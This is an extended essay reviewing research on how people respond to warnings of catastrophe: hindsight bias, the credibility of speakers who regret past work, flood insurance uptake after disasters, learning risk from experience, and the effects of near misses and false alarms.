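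Caruso, Latham and Miller summarise earlier research which found that people react more strongly to things that seem to be approaching, that they are unsure about or that they can control. Future events are more likely than past ones to have these features, so each could make people feel more strongly about the future. They argue that people carry these habits over to cases where they do not apply. Someone might therefore feel more strongly about an imaginary task next month than about the same task last month, even though both are described with equal certainty.

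In CU Boulder's *Hindsight may be 20/20, but people feel more strongly about the future*, Van Boven gives the example of a presentation at work. Nervousness rises as the day approaches and falls as soon as the talk is over, even though it is still recent. Outside the laboratory, uncertainty and control change at that moment too, because the speaker no longer wonders how the talk will go and can no longer rehearse. The experiments try to hold both constant and vary only whether the event is past or future, so Van Boven compares them to a drug trial in which the placebo copies the drug's side effects. Such a trial measures the active ingredient's effect precisely but underestimates how much better patients feel when they take the drug in ordinary life. By the same reasoning, the small differences in the laboratory would underestimate how much more strongly people feel about real future events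 than about past ones.

That argument works for a presentation but much less well for a warning of catastrophe. The speaker knows that the talk will take place and is unsure only how it will go. Someone warned of a pandemic is unsure whether it will happen at all, which is a reason to feel less about it. The talk also has a date that gets closer each day, which a possible pandemic lacks. The speaker can prepare, as can a homeowner who moves the boiler upstairs in case of a flood, but one citizen can do almost nothing about a nuclear war. So the features that strengthen feelings about ordinary future events are often missing from warnings of catastrophe, or have the opposite effect. The experiments on holidays and office work did not test this.

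People usually discount gains more than losses, meaning that gains lose value faster than losses as they become more distant in time. In six studies with 1,077 participants, Molouki, Hardisty and Caruso (2019), in *The Sign Effect in Past and Future Discounting*, found that this difference was stronger for future events than for past ones. They linked it to what people felt while anticipating or remembering the events, and ruled out uncertainty as the explanation. A distant future loss thus keeps its importance better than a distant future gain. This should help people who warn of losses, and it is a further hint that warnings are not hard to credit simply because they concern the future.

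If the date alone does not weaken feeling, many warnings must be weak largely because of other things that usually accompany a future date. The most likely are doubt about whether the harm will happen, lack of detail and the burden of acting. But this is an argument by elimination, and the experiments do not show how much each of these matters, or how much of the difference is instead due to the named victims and clear blame in accounts of past catastrophes.

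The argument also assumes that results from small, personal events apply to enormous ones. Participants had been through Thanksgiving and boring work before, and could easily picture them again. The date itself may matter more for events that nobody has experienced. The experiments also measured feeling and value rather than belief. Nobody in the Thanksgiving experiment doubted that Thanksgiving would come, so the results cannot show whether people believe forecasts as readily as they should.

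### Memories and imagined futures

Lack of detail is the easiest of these causes to study in a laboratory. Arnaud D'Argembeau and Martial Van der Linden (2004), in *Phenomenal Characteristics Associated with Projecting Oneself Back into the Past and Forward into the Future*, asked people to remember events from their own past and imagine events in their own future. The memories contained more sensory detail than the imagined events, and people had a clearer sense of where and when the remembered events took place. Both remembered and imagined events were more detailed when they were closer to the present.

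*Chinese and Australians showed difference in mental time travel* reports a similar result for about 230 people in two cultures. Participants described specific events, rather than vague or general ones, about 1.6 times as often when recalling the past as when imagining the future. The two groups did not differ reliably on this measure.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Van Boven and Ashworth, whose participants reported picturing future events more extensively than past ones. Both can be true if people put more effort into picturing the future but form a less detailed picture. The familiarity of the events probably matters too. People imagining next Thanksgiving can draw on memories of the table, the relatives and the arguments from previous years, but they have far fewer relevant memories to draw on when they try to imagine the first use of a new weapon.

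The memory experiments apply more directly to speakers than to listeners. A survivor of a dam failure remembers it, but most listeners were not there. They have to imagine a dam failure whether it is past or future, so a past one is easier for them to picture only if the survivor passes on the details.

An experiment by Caruso, Latham and Miller counts against assuming that people will care more about any future event, or pay more to avoid it, once they imagine it clearly. Before saying how much pay they would want for five hours of data entry, half the participants imagined the office, the computer and the stack of papers, and wrote down what they had pictured. The other half did simple sums. Those who had pictured the work asked for less money for future work than those who had done sums, but picturing the work made no difference to the pay they asked for past work. Picturing five hours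 of typing may make it seem more bearable, whereas picturing a flood may make it seem worse.

People are especially unlikely to imagine their own wrongdoing. *Morality across time* compared memories with imagined future events and found that when people pictured themselves acting in morally significant ways, they almost always did the right thing, whereas their memories included more cases of doing wrong. Memories with a moral element also came with more intense emotion than other memories. These findings may partly explain why regret is easier to express than to anticipate. After helping to cause a disaster, an engineer can remember the decision, the room and the people who objected. Before the decision, the same engineer probably pictured it going well, which would have made a warning harder to believe.

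### How hindsight changes an old warning

Hindsight bias affects belief rather than feeling. The classic demonstration is Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). People read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which few of them knew anything about. The war could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with no peace settlement or a stalemate with one. One group read no ending, and four other groups each read a different ending presented as true. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

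People gave a higher probability to whichever ending they had read. The average estimate for a British victory was 34% among people who had read no ending and 57% among those who had read that the British won. For a Gurkha victory it rose from 21% to 38%, for a stalemate without a settlement from 32% to 48%, and for a stalemate with one from 12% to 27%. At most one of these endings could be true, so correct knowledge of how the war went cannot explain all the increases. Readers also gave more importance to the facts in the account that fitted the ending they had read.

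Suppose a British officer had warned in 1814 that the Gurkhas might win. In Fischhoff's experiment, readers who were not given an ending put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 21%. Readers who thought the Gurkhas had won put it at 38%, and readers who thought the British had won put it at 14%. The officer's warning would therefore look almost three times as strong after a British defeat as after a victory, although the evidence for it was the same. If a precaution was justified only when the danger was above 30%, a commander who ignored the warning made a reasonable decision. After a defeat, though, an inquiry would probably conclude that he had ignored a danger well above that threshold.

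In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it, and they still overestimated what they would have known. In a third, people who knew the outcome overestimated what others had been able to foresee without that knowledge. People usually make these two judgments after a disaster, when they ask whether they should have seen it coming and whether the officials should have.

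Unlike the pay experiments, this result has been supported by later research. *Retrospective and Prospective Hindsight Bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found the bias again, with an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39. These effects are moderate. They could easily change a judgment about a warning that was close to the threshold for action, but they would not make a baseless rumor seem clearly true.

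A real file of old documents contains even more details that can look like warnings in hindsight than Fischhoff's short account does. An engineer's report on a dam might mention a crack on page 12, a leaking valve on page 20 and thirty other defects that never caused trouble. After the dam fails at the crack, page 12 reads like a clear warning and few people pay attention to the rest. Something similar probably happened with the documents on Rwanda that Meyer and colleagues checked.

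The same bias can affect testimony of regret. People who say they should have known may be sincere and still overestimate what they could have known at the time. Their listeners also know the outcome, so they are likely to find this claim more convincing than they should, even if the rest of the testimony is accurate.

Hindsight may also make the next warning easier to dismiss. People remember the warning before the last disaster as clear because they now know which signs mattered. A new warning comes with irrelevant details and competing explanations, so it seems weak by comparison, even if the evidence for it is as good as the evidence for the old one was at the time.

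## Experiments on speakers who admit a mistake

Hindsight can make testimony of regret more convincing than it should be, but people may also believe it for other reasons. They may trust a speaker who has something to lose by confessing. Or the speaker may give a good argument, which could persuade people equally well if it came from someone with nothing to confess. Psychologists have tried since at least the 1950s to separate the speaker's influence from the argument's, though few of their experiments involved regret or catastrophe.

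### Arguing against one's own interest

When people hear an opinion, they often ask why the speaker holds it. Listeners discount a dam owner's statement that the dam is safe, because the owner's financial interest would explain the statement whether or not it is true. If the owner says instead that the dam is dangerous, self-interest cannot explain the statement, and the most likely remaining explanation is that the dam really is dangerous. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) relates this reasoning to two principles that the psychologist Harold Kelley called discounting and augmentation.

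By Bayes' rule, a listener is right to give more weight to a warning that goes against the speaker's interest. Suppose again that 1% of dams will fail. A contractor who sells repairs warns about 90% of the dams that would fail and 45% of the sound ones. The contractor's warning is only twice as likely for a dangerous dam as for a sound one, so it raises the chance of failure to about 2%. An engineer who would lose a job by speaking out warns about 20% of the dams that would fail and 0.5% of the sound ones. The engineer's warning is forty times as likely for a dangerous dam, so it raises the chance to about 29%. It therefore deserves more belief than the warning from the independent forecaster in the earlier example, which raised the chance to 7.5%. The engineer's silence is little comfort, however, because the engineer says nothing about 80% of the dams that would fail.

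In an early test by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive, according to Rozenberg Quarterly's *being human chapter 8 persuasion*, which cites the experiment as an example of people trusting those who argue against their own interest. Wood lists it among nine studies in which speakers who took an unexpected position generally seemed more honest, expert and impartial, and changed more minds, than speakers who took the expected one. The effect did not always appear, and few of the researchers had checked what listeners expected the speaker to say.

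Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) tested what listeners infer about such speakers. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal quickly and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favor of protecting the river. Some participants learned that he had previously worked either with industry or with environmentalists. Others learned instead that his audience was either company workers or a mix of environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism.

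The lawyer was more persuasive when his position surprised listeners. When they expected it because he had worked with environmentalists, they thought he was sincere but had a one-sided view of the facts, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. When they expected it because he was speaking to environmentalists, they suspected him of saying what the audience wanted to hear, a reporting bias.

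Both doubts can apply to people who talk about catastrophes. A lifelong opponent of dams who warns about a particular dam may seem sincere but one-sided. An official who expresses remorse to a hall full of flood victims may be saying what the audience wants to hear. The second example fits poorly with the claim that people believe confessions because confessing harms the speaker. After a disaster, remorse is often expected and may do the speaker less harm than defiance. The same theory implies that regret should be more credible before a disaster, when colleagues and employers would prefer the speaker to keep quiet.

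Wood's own follow-up is less clear about persuasion. In the main comparison, 288 female psychology students read two interviews with a student called Jim H. In the first he gave his views on free speech, and in the second he took a position on restricting pornography on campus that opposed the reader's own. Readers thought him less biased when this position did not fit his views on free speech, and they attributed it more to the factual evidence. But the difference in how far they changed their minds was only marginally significant, and the thesis contradicts itself about the direction. According to the results section, the expected position persuaded more people, but according to the discussion, the unexpected one did.

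Readers recalled fewer of Jim's arguments when his position was unexpected than when they knew nothing about his background. Wood suggests that they had already found a reason to trust him and so paid less attention to what he said. An earlier experiment by Eagly and Chaiken found the opposite, but it used topics that mattered more to students, including their job prospects. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, also found that the listener's stake in a topic matters. Participants who expected to discuss the topic later changed their minds more after reading six arguments than after reading two, and liking the speaker made no difference. This suggests that a speaker's personal story counts for less with people who expect to need the arguments, although the study tested likability rather than honesty.

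### A campaigner who changed his mind

The most direct modern test uses a real speech by Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist who had helped lead the movement against genetically modified (GM) crops before he began to defend them. He explained the change at a farming conference in Oxford in 2013. In *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, Lyons, Hasell and colleagues showed excerpts from the speech to 727 American adults in 2017.

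One group watched a 90-second video in which Lynas simply argued for GM crops. He said that they need less insecticide, they bring billions of dollars in benefits to farmers in developing countries, farmers wanted them so much that they pirated the seeds, and the technology is safer and more precise than conventional breeding. In a second video of about the same length, he first described his old beliefs, the reverse of these four points, and then rejected them as myths. A third video, more than three minutes long, added his reasons for changing his mind. He had realized he was defending science on climate change while rejecting it on GM crops, and had then read more of the scientific literature.

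Both conversion videos made his arguments seem stronger, by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale. In the statistical model, this increase is associated with a rise of 0.15 in favorable attitudes to GM food, which is a fifth of a standard deviation. His credibility rose by only 0.02 points in the short conversion video and 0.13 in the long one, and neither rise was statistically significant. Lyons and colleagues therefore concluded that the conversion worked because his arguments seemed stronger, and not because he had something to lose by admitting a mistake.

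The overall effect was smaller than 0.15 because the model also includes slight negative effects of the conversion videos that did not pass through argument strength or credibility. Adding all the paths gives a difference in attitude of about 0.08 for the short conversion video and 0.13 for the long one, or between a tenth and a sixth of a standard deviation. An effect this size would matter in a national campaign but be hard to notice among thirty people.

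Lyons and colleagues suggest that a surprising message makes people examine the argument more closely, and they cite earlier research in which messages that raised and answered objections did better than one-sided messages. Lyons stressed the second point in a 2019 press release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, crediting the "two-sided nature" of the message. The results for the long video support him, since the arguments seemed no stronger to people who heard how Lynas came to change his mind than to people who heard only that he had. But a lifelong supporter of GM crops could also have answered objections, and the experiment included no such speaker, so it cannot show that the conversion itself added anything.

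The speaker's credibility may also matter more than the study suggests. The title card in the video without a conversion still introduced Lynas as the author of two books on climate change who was in favor of GM crops. Many viewers would have found that surprising in an environmentalist, and 54% of that video's viewers said afterward that he had changed his mind, compared with just over 90% of those who saw a conversion video. Viewers in the comparison group may therefore already have trusted him more for taking an unexpected side. The measure of argument strength is also a problem, because it included whether each argument had made viewers feel confident about GM crops, which is close to the attitude it was supposed to explain. Viewers also rated the arguments after giving their attitudes, so some may have judged them strong because they already agreed with the conclusion.

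How long people stay persuaded depends on whether they were responding to the speaker or to the argument. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, found that people at first discounted material from sources they thought untrustworthy, but came to accept it as they stopped connecting it with its source. If the effect of trust fades in the same way, a respected convert's advantage would fade too. Lyons and colleagues expect attitudes that rest on strong arguments to last, but they measured attitudes only once, shortly after the video.

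Lynas also withdrew a warning he had once given, while most people who regret their part in a dangerous technology change their minds in the opposite direction. Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that a speaker who moves from supporting something to opposing it might have a different effect. Only 19% of their participants rated the subject very or extremely important.

### Regret before and after the harm

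Some speakers regret work that has already caused harm, and others regret work that they expect to cause harm, but writers on warnings often treat them as the same kind of speaker. For example, three engineers might all say that a certain type of dam is unsafe. Alice designed one that collapsed last spring, and regrets it. Ben designed one that is still standing, and regrets it because he now expects it to fail. Carla has never worked on such a dam. Einstein after Hiroshima resembles Alice, at least in the popular version of his story, while Geoffrey Hinton and Jacob Coxon, who have warned about AI after working on it, are closer to Ben.

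Alice has two advantages over Carla. She is speaking against her own interest, and a collapsed dam supports what she says. An experiment by Levine and Valle (1975), described by Lyons and colleagues, comes close to comparing speakers like these. Listeners to a message against alcohol rated a reformed alcoholic more favorably than someone who had never drunk. But the reformed alcoholic also knew more about drinking, so the result may reflect experience rather than regret. A fairer test would compare the reformed alcoholic with a doctor who had treated alcoholics for thirty years.

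In an experiment by Dutton (1973), listeners trusted speakers who had given up a comfortable position on principle more than speakers who kept to their organization's line, and changed their opinions more after hearing them. This suggests that Ben, who resembles the first group, would be more persuasive than a colleague who still defends the dam. We can't infer from this whether he would be more persuasive than Carla, who has no organization to defend.

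Carla may also gain some trust by taking a clear stand. *The impact of moral judgment on bystanders' interpersonal trust* reports that people trusted someone who condemned a moral violation more than someone who was neutral about it or approved of it. The result is sometimes relevant to whistleblowers, who also condemn what they have seen. But a whistleblower accuses colleagues and may have shared in the wrongdoing, which could raise or lower an audience's trust.

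The comparison between Alice and Ben matters most for finding out whether a disaster has to happen before people believe someone who regrets their work. Both engineers confess to a part in the danger, and the main difference is that only Alice's dam has failed. None of these experiments makes that comparison. Levine and Valle's reformed alcoholic had already been harmed by drink, Dutton's speakers had left a career, and Lynas regretted opposing a technology that he now thought safe. An experimenter could adapt the fair test described earlier by using Alice and Ben as the speakers, then add Carla to measure the effect of the confession. If people believed Alice far more than Ben, and Ben no more than Carla, the collapse would account for most of Alice's added credibility and her regret for very little.

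### How a confession can lower trust

Ben's confession can make listeners trust his honesty more and his competence less. He was confident when he designed the dam and now says he was wrong, so they may wonder why his judgment should be better this time.

Admitting a mistake can make a speaker less believable overall. The frightened engineer's warning raised listeners' estimate of the chance of failure to 29% because such an engineer seldom warned about a sound dam. Suppose listeners conclude from Ben's history of misjudgment that he would warn about 4% of sound dams instead of 0.5%. His warning is then only five times as likely for a dangerous dam as for a sound one, and it raises their estimate to just under 5%. He would be less believable than the independent forecaster, even though nobody doubted his sincerity. This problem affects Alice less, because listeners can know that her dam collapsed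 without relying on her judgment. They would have to rely on it if she went on to say which other dams are dangerous.

Lyons and colleagues cite Reich and Tormala (2013), who argue that a speaker who contradicts an earlier opinion becomes more persuasive if listeners attribute the change to a respectable cause, such as new information or more careful thought. Listeners who suspect that someone has manipulated the speaker have no such reason to be impressed. The Lynas experiment also measured how people explained the change of mind, and the conversion videos did not reliably affect their explanations.

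A speaker's reputation may also make a difference. *The effect of a pratfall on increasing interpersonal attractiveness* (Aronson, 1966) found that a clumsy blunder made an impressive person more likable and a mediocre person less so. By analogy, a famous scientist might survive a confession that would ruin an unknown engineer. But Aronson measured liking, and people can like someone who spills coffee without trusting that person to inspect a dam. The finding also may not apply to a blunder that contributed to many deaths.

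In the Lynas experiment, the confession did not lower Lynas's credibility on average. The credibility scale combined ratings of his honesty, accuracy and expertise, so a gain in one could have hidden a loss in another. However, people who rated him highly on one quality tended to rate him highly on the others.

Listeners may also react in opposite ways, which an average would not show. In an experiment reported in *When research is me-search*, participants judged a scientist, Dr. Lohr, who either did or did not have a personal connection to veganism. The connection made people who favored veganism trust Dr. Lohr more and people who disliked it trust Dr. Lohr less. Dr. Lohr had not admitted a mistake, but an engineer's past work on a dam is also a personal connection, and opponents of dams might see it as experience while supporters see it as the source of a grudge. Lyons and colleagues looked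 for a similar split among their viewers and did not find one. The conversion videos worked through argument strength to much the same extent whether or not viewers considered themselves environmentalists.

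## What people do after disasters, near misses and false alarms

Buying flood insurance is stronger evidence of concern than telling an interviewer about it, because insurance costs money every year. In the United States, ordinary home insurance does not cover flood damage, and owners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy. For decades, nearly all of these policies came from a federal program that based its prices on flood maps and engineering data, not on whether a house had just flooded. Prices therefore stayed about the same after a flood, so changes in the number of policies are a fairly good measure of how people respond to a disaster.

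### Insurance after a flood

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, matched federal flood insurance policies from 1990 to 2007 to 643 floods that the president declared disasters. He compared each community's policies per person in the years around a flood with those in the year before it. The statistical model removed the effects of lasting differences between communities, such as their position on a river, and of anything that affected a whole state in the same year, such as a recession. Chance largely determines which of several communities with similar geography floods in a given year, so Gallagher attributes the remaining change to the flood.

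Gallagher's sample contained 10,841 communities, according to his summary for general readers, *Homeowners forget about past floods when assessing flood risk* (2014). The number of flood insurance policies showed no trend before a flood. It was 8% higher in the year of the flood and 9% higher the year after, then fell steadily. After nine years, he could no longer distinguish it from the level before the flood. When another flood hit the same community, the number rose and fell in the same way.

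The rise is much smaller than it may sound, because it is 9% of existing policies, not of all homes. Carrier Management (2025) reports a federal estimate that about 4% of American homeowners have flood insurance. In a town of 10,000 homes with that level of coverage, 400 would have a policy before the flood and 436 the year after, leaving 9,564 without one. Flood-prone towns usually have more policies than this, and some uninsured households are on high ground and don't need one. Still, *Flood Underinsurance* (2024), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, estimates that 70% of uninsured households would gain from buying a policy. If all of those households bought one after a flood, the increase would be many times larger.

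Gallagher also looked at communities that had not flooded but received the same local television news as one that had. The number of flood insurance policies rose there by about 3%, a third of the increase in flooded communities. It stayed higher for about six years. Stations in markets with a major flood broadcast more than three times as many flood stories as stations elsewhere. Within a market, the increase did not depend on a community's distance from the flood, even though the Minneapolis market stretches more than 400 miles. People also did not respond more when the flooded county had a flood history very similar to their own, which should have made its flood more relevant.

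These viewers had lost nothing themselves and had only seen accounts of other people's losses, so of everyone in the flood records, they most resemble the audience for an account of a past catastrophe. The accounts led some of them to act, apparently because floods were in the news rather than because they had worked out what this flood implied for their own street.

Later studies found increases of a similar size that ended sooner. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke (2023), in *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households*, studied places where insurance is voluntary. A flood disaster raised coverage by 7% the following year, but the effect was gone after five years. The increase was substantially larger if there had also been a flood the year before, and it faded faster in inland states.

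Kousky (2016), in *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?*, questioned whether such increases reflect a change of mind. Along the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, a hurricane raised the number of policies by 7.2%, and the effect was gone within three years. Households in high-risk areas that accept federal disaster grants must buy flood insurance. When Kousky excluded the policies required by this rule, the increase was only 1.5%. A family that buys a policy to keep its grant may have learned nothing about floods.

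However, the rule cannot explain all of the increase. People in Gallagher's unflooded communities who saw the floods on television had no damage to claim for, and Choi and colleagues found a 7% increase in places where insurance was voluntary. The grants probably explain much of the increase in badly damaged, high-risk areas, but much less of it elsewhere.

### Forgetting or reasonable learning

The number of flood insurance policies rises after a flood, but the increase disappears within a decade. Forgetfulness could explain the decline, but a sensible owner should also lower their estimate of the risk a little after each dry year, so the decline is not by itself a sign of error. The dispute is about whether the number of policies rises more sharply and falls more quickly than it would if owners used all the available evidence.

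Suppose two towns each had five floods in the last fifty years, and property owners estimate the yearly risk by dividing floods by years, which gives 10%. The next year one town floods and the other does not. Owners in the flooded town should estimate 6 in 51, or 11.8%, and owners in the dry town 5 in 51, or 9.8%. After ten more years without a flood in either town, the estimates are 9.8% and 8.2%. The extra flood makes a difference of only about two percentage points between the towns, and most of that difference remains a decade later.

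Now suppose that owners count only the last ten years, and that each town had one flood in the ten years before the new flood. The flooded town's estimate jumps to 20% while the dry town's stays at 10%. Ten dry years later, the new flood has dropped out of the count and the two towns' estimates are equal again. This looks much more like what Gallagher found.

His own model allows for more gradual forgetting. It multiplies the weight of each past year by a factor δ for every year that passes, so δ = 1 means owners remember everything equally, and anything lower means old floods gradually stop counting. No version with δ = 1 and a full flood history could match both the size of the jump and the speed of the decline, and the best fit always had δ below 1. In longer county records, going back to 1980, the effect took about 15 years to disappear, according to the American Economic Association's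 *Will there be a spike in flood insurance take-up in 2016?* (2016). It would have lasted about 15 years longer if owners had full memories.

The number of flood insurance policies may fall in the years after a flood because people forget it, or because they move away and the people who buy their houses have never heard of it. The records do not show which, because they count policies and do not follow households. Gallagher estimated that 5.5% of a typical county's residents arrive each year. If they replaced existing residents at random, about 40% of the population would be new after nine years. A version of the model in which people remember perfectly, but know only about floods since they arrived, could also match the records under many assumptions. The number of policies fell faster in growing communities, as it would if turnover caused the decline, but counties with more newcomers did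 not respond to floods significantly differently. Under either explanation, fewer people in the town have insurance when the next flood comes.

The best evidence that some people learn and remember comes from New York after Hurricane Sandy. *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery* (Petkov and Ortega, 2024) compares the official flood zone, where the chance of a flood is at least 1% a year, with the area up to 250 meters outside it. In October 2012 Sandy flooded 87% of the buildings in the zone and 32% of those just outside. Insurance take-up rose sharply in both areas the following year. Inside the zone, the increase was gone after three years. People who accept federal grants must stay insured for the same length of time, and the types of policy bought suggest that most buyers in the zone were meeting this requirement.

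Just outside the zone, the increase lasted. Neighborhoods there had about 26 policies for every 100 buildings before the storm. A year after the storm, they had about 17 more per 100, and the figure was still near that level in 2021, when the data end. Petkov and Ortega conclude that many of these owners had underestimated their risk until the flood, then changed their beliefs permanently. People inside the zone had less to learn, because the official map already showed that they were in danger.

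This supports a more favorable view of how people learn, in which a disaster has a lasting effect when it gives them new information. But the evidence comes from one storm in one city, and insurance was cheap outside the zone. Some owners inside the zone may also have come to expect more floods but dropped their policies because they could not afford them. In the later journal version, *Learning from experience*, Ortega argues that more detailed information about flood risk could persuade people to insure before a catastrophe. Owners just outside the zone are most likely to benefit, since the line on the map had misled many of them.

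### Learning the odds from experience

Laboratory experiments suggest one reason quiet years have so much influence. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked 100 students in Israel to choose between pairs of options that paid small sums of real money. Half the students read the odds. The other half saw two buttons on a screen and had to learn what each paid by pressing it as many times as they liked before making a choice that counted.

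One of the pairs resembles a decision about insurance. Students could accept a sure loss of 3 points, like a premium, or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, so the sure loss is slightly better. Of the students who read the odds, 64% accepted the sure loss, compared with 28% of those who had learned by pressing the buttons. Across all six pairs, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Students who read the odds chose as if they gave rare events too much weight, while those who learned from experience chose as if they gave them too little.

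Much of the difference arose because students stopped pressing the buttons early. The median student pressed the two buttons a total of 15 times. Someone who tries a 10% risk seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. In the insurance-like pair, all 12 students who had seen the big loss less often than the true odds would predict took the gamble, compared with only 6 of the 13 who had seen it at least that often. Students also relied more on what they had seen recently. The outcomes in the second half of their trials predicted 75% of their choices, compared with only 59% for the first half.

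The effect is usually smaller than it was in the original experiment. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig) combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and found an average difference of 9.7 percentage points on a measure like the original one. The difference was about 20 points when one option was safe, as insurance is, and almost zero when both were risky. Small samples were the main cause, but some of the difference remained when the researchers removed their effect. *Sample decisions with description and experience* (Klingebiel and Zhu, 2023) suggests that part of it may be reasonable, since people who have seen only a sample have less reason than people who know the exact odds to be confident about which option is better.

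Homeowners have even less chance to learn from experience than the students had. With a 1% yearly risk, most owners will go through a thirty-year mortgage without a single flood, and those uneventful years make the risk seem negligible. For owners who have just been flooded, the recent experience makes floods seem common. A rise in demand for insurance after a flood and a decline in dry years is roughly what one would expect from these experiments. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Reducing Losses From Extreme Events* describes a similar pattern in California, where demand for earthquake insurance rose considerably after the 1994 Northridge earthquake but relatively few homeowners have it now.

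A warning is a description, so people may give it plenty of weight at first and then less and less as nothing happens. The experiments did not test this, because each student learned from either a description or experience, whereas a homeowner gets a flood map and then decades of dry weather. People who read about a rare risk also do not reliably overreact to it. Petkov and Ortega cite an estimate that only about half of the properties in official flood zones nationwide have flood insurance, although the law requires it for many mortgages. One possible reason is that homeowners who have seen both the map and the dry years trust the dry years more than the map.

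### When a narrow escape is reassuring

A near miss can mislead people even more than a quiet year. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) asked participants whether they would buy flood insurance. Those given information about past near misses were less likely to buy it than those who were not, including among people with a special interest in risk and natural disasters. In a second study, participants decided whether to evacuate before a hurricane. Information about a near miss still had a strong effect when the researchers varied the stated probability of damage.

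The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a town, residents can correctly conclude either that the town came through safely or that it was almost destroyed. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern appeared in decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in the hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of expertise.

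In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) found that people who heard about a harmless near miss in an earlier storm were less likely to protect themselves than people who heard nothing about earlier storms. Hearing about a near miss with obvious signs of harm did not have this effect. The harmless version also made people more optimistic in general, which helps explain their choices, but it did not change their willingness to take risks.

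Dillon thinks near misses change how dangerous a hazard seems, not how likely people think it is. In *Close encounters*, a summary of this research, she argues that the facts about cost and probability may therefore not be enough to make people act. If she is right, someone can still believe a hurricane forecast after a lucky escape but be less moved by it than before. A more precise forecast will not help much, but describing what the storm would have done if it had come ashore twenty miles to the south should help more.

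Feeling safer after a near miss is sometimes reasonable. Suppose half the houses in a town are sturdy and have a 95% chance of surviving a direct hit from a hurricane, while the rest have a 50% chance. An owner whose house survives a direct hit should raise the probability that it is sturdy from 50% to about 66%. But if the storm turned out to sea, the owner has learned nothing about the house because it was never tested. People go wrong when they treat a storm that missed as if it were a hit the house survived, and the two kinds of escape are often hard to tell apart. People who argue about a contained AI incident face the same difficulty, since good safeguards and good luck can produce the same result.

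People also differ in whether they generally tend to interpret near misses as signs of danger or of safety. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 respondents, that measures this tendency. Respondents' scores helped predict how they would respond to a described near miss, so the same account of an escape will probably alarm some listeners and reassure others.

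Most of these experiments used imaginary situations, and a real escape may not have the same effect. In August 2011, fourteen months before Sandy, Hurricane Irene approached New York. All public transport stopped, and several hospitals and many nursing homes in flood-prone areas evacuated their patients, but flooding in the city was limited. Petkov and Ortega found that insurance coverage hardly changed afterwards. Irene therefore did not make New Yorkers noticeably less careful, but it did not persuade many of them to insure either.

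### How much false alarms matter

People can see the same storm as a near miss or as a false alarm. Before Hurricane Irma in 2017, residents of Miami heard for days that a Category 5 storm was heading for them. It struck the Florida Keys instead, and Miami got winds closer to Category 2, as the Center for Advanced Hindsight's *The Psychology of Riding it Out* recounts. A forecaster would say the city had been lucky, but a resident who had spent two days in traffic might say the forecasters had been wrong. Officials worry about a "cry wolf" effect, in which that resident stays at home next time.

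One early study of real storms found no such effect. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the coast later that season. According to Dillon, a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the unnecessary evacuation for Bertha played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran.

Tornadoes provide more cases, and the strongest evidence that false alarms do harm. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) studied US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and compared areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings after which no tornado came. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado could be expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more. They allowed for other influences on casualties, but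 they did not observe how people responded to warnings, and some other difference between the areas could still account for part of the result.

Surveys of how people respond to warnings have produced conflicting results. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, even though their impressions of how often false alarms occurred did not match the official record. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found no relation between a county's false-alarm ratio and what people did. Residents who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Most people also overestimated how accurate the warnings were.

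About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but sheltering takes only a few minutes in a basement, so it can be worth doing even when the warning is probably wrong. The results for tornadoes therefore may not apply to warnings that take much more time or money to act on. Evacuating a coast takes days and a good deal of money, so after a false alarm people have more reason to hesitate before doing it again.

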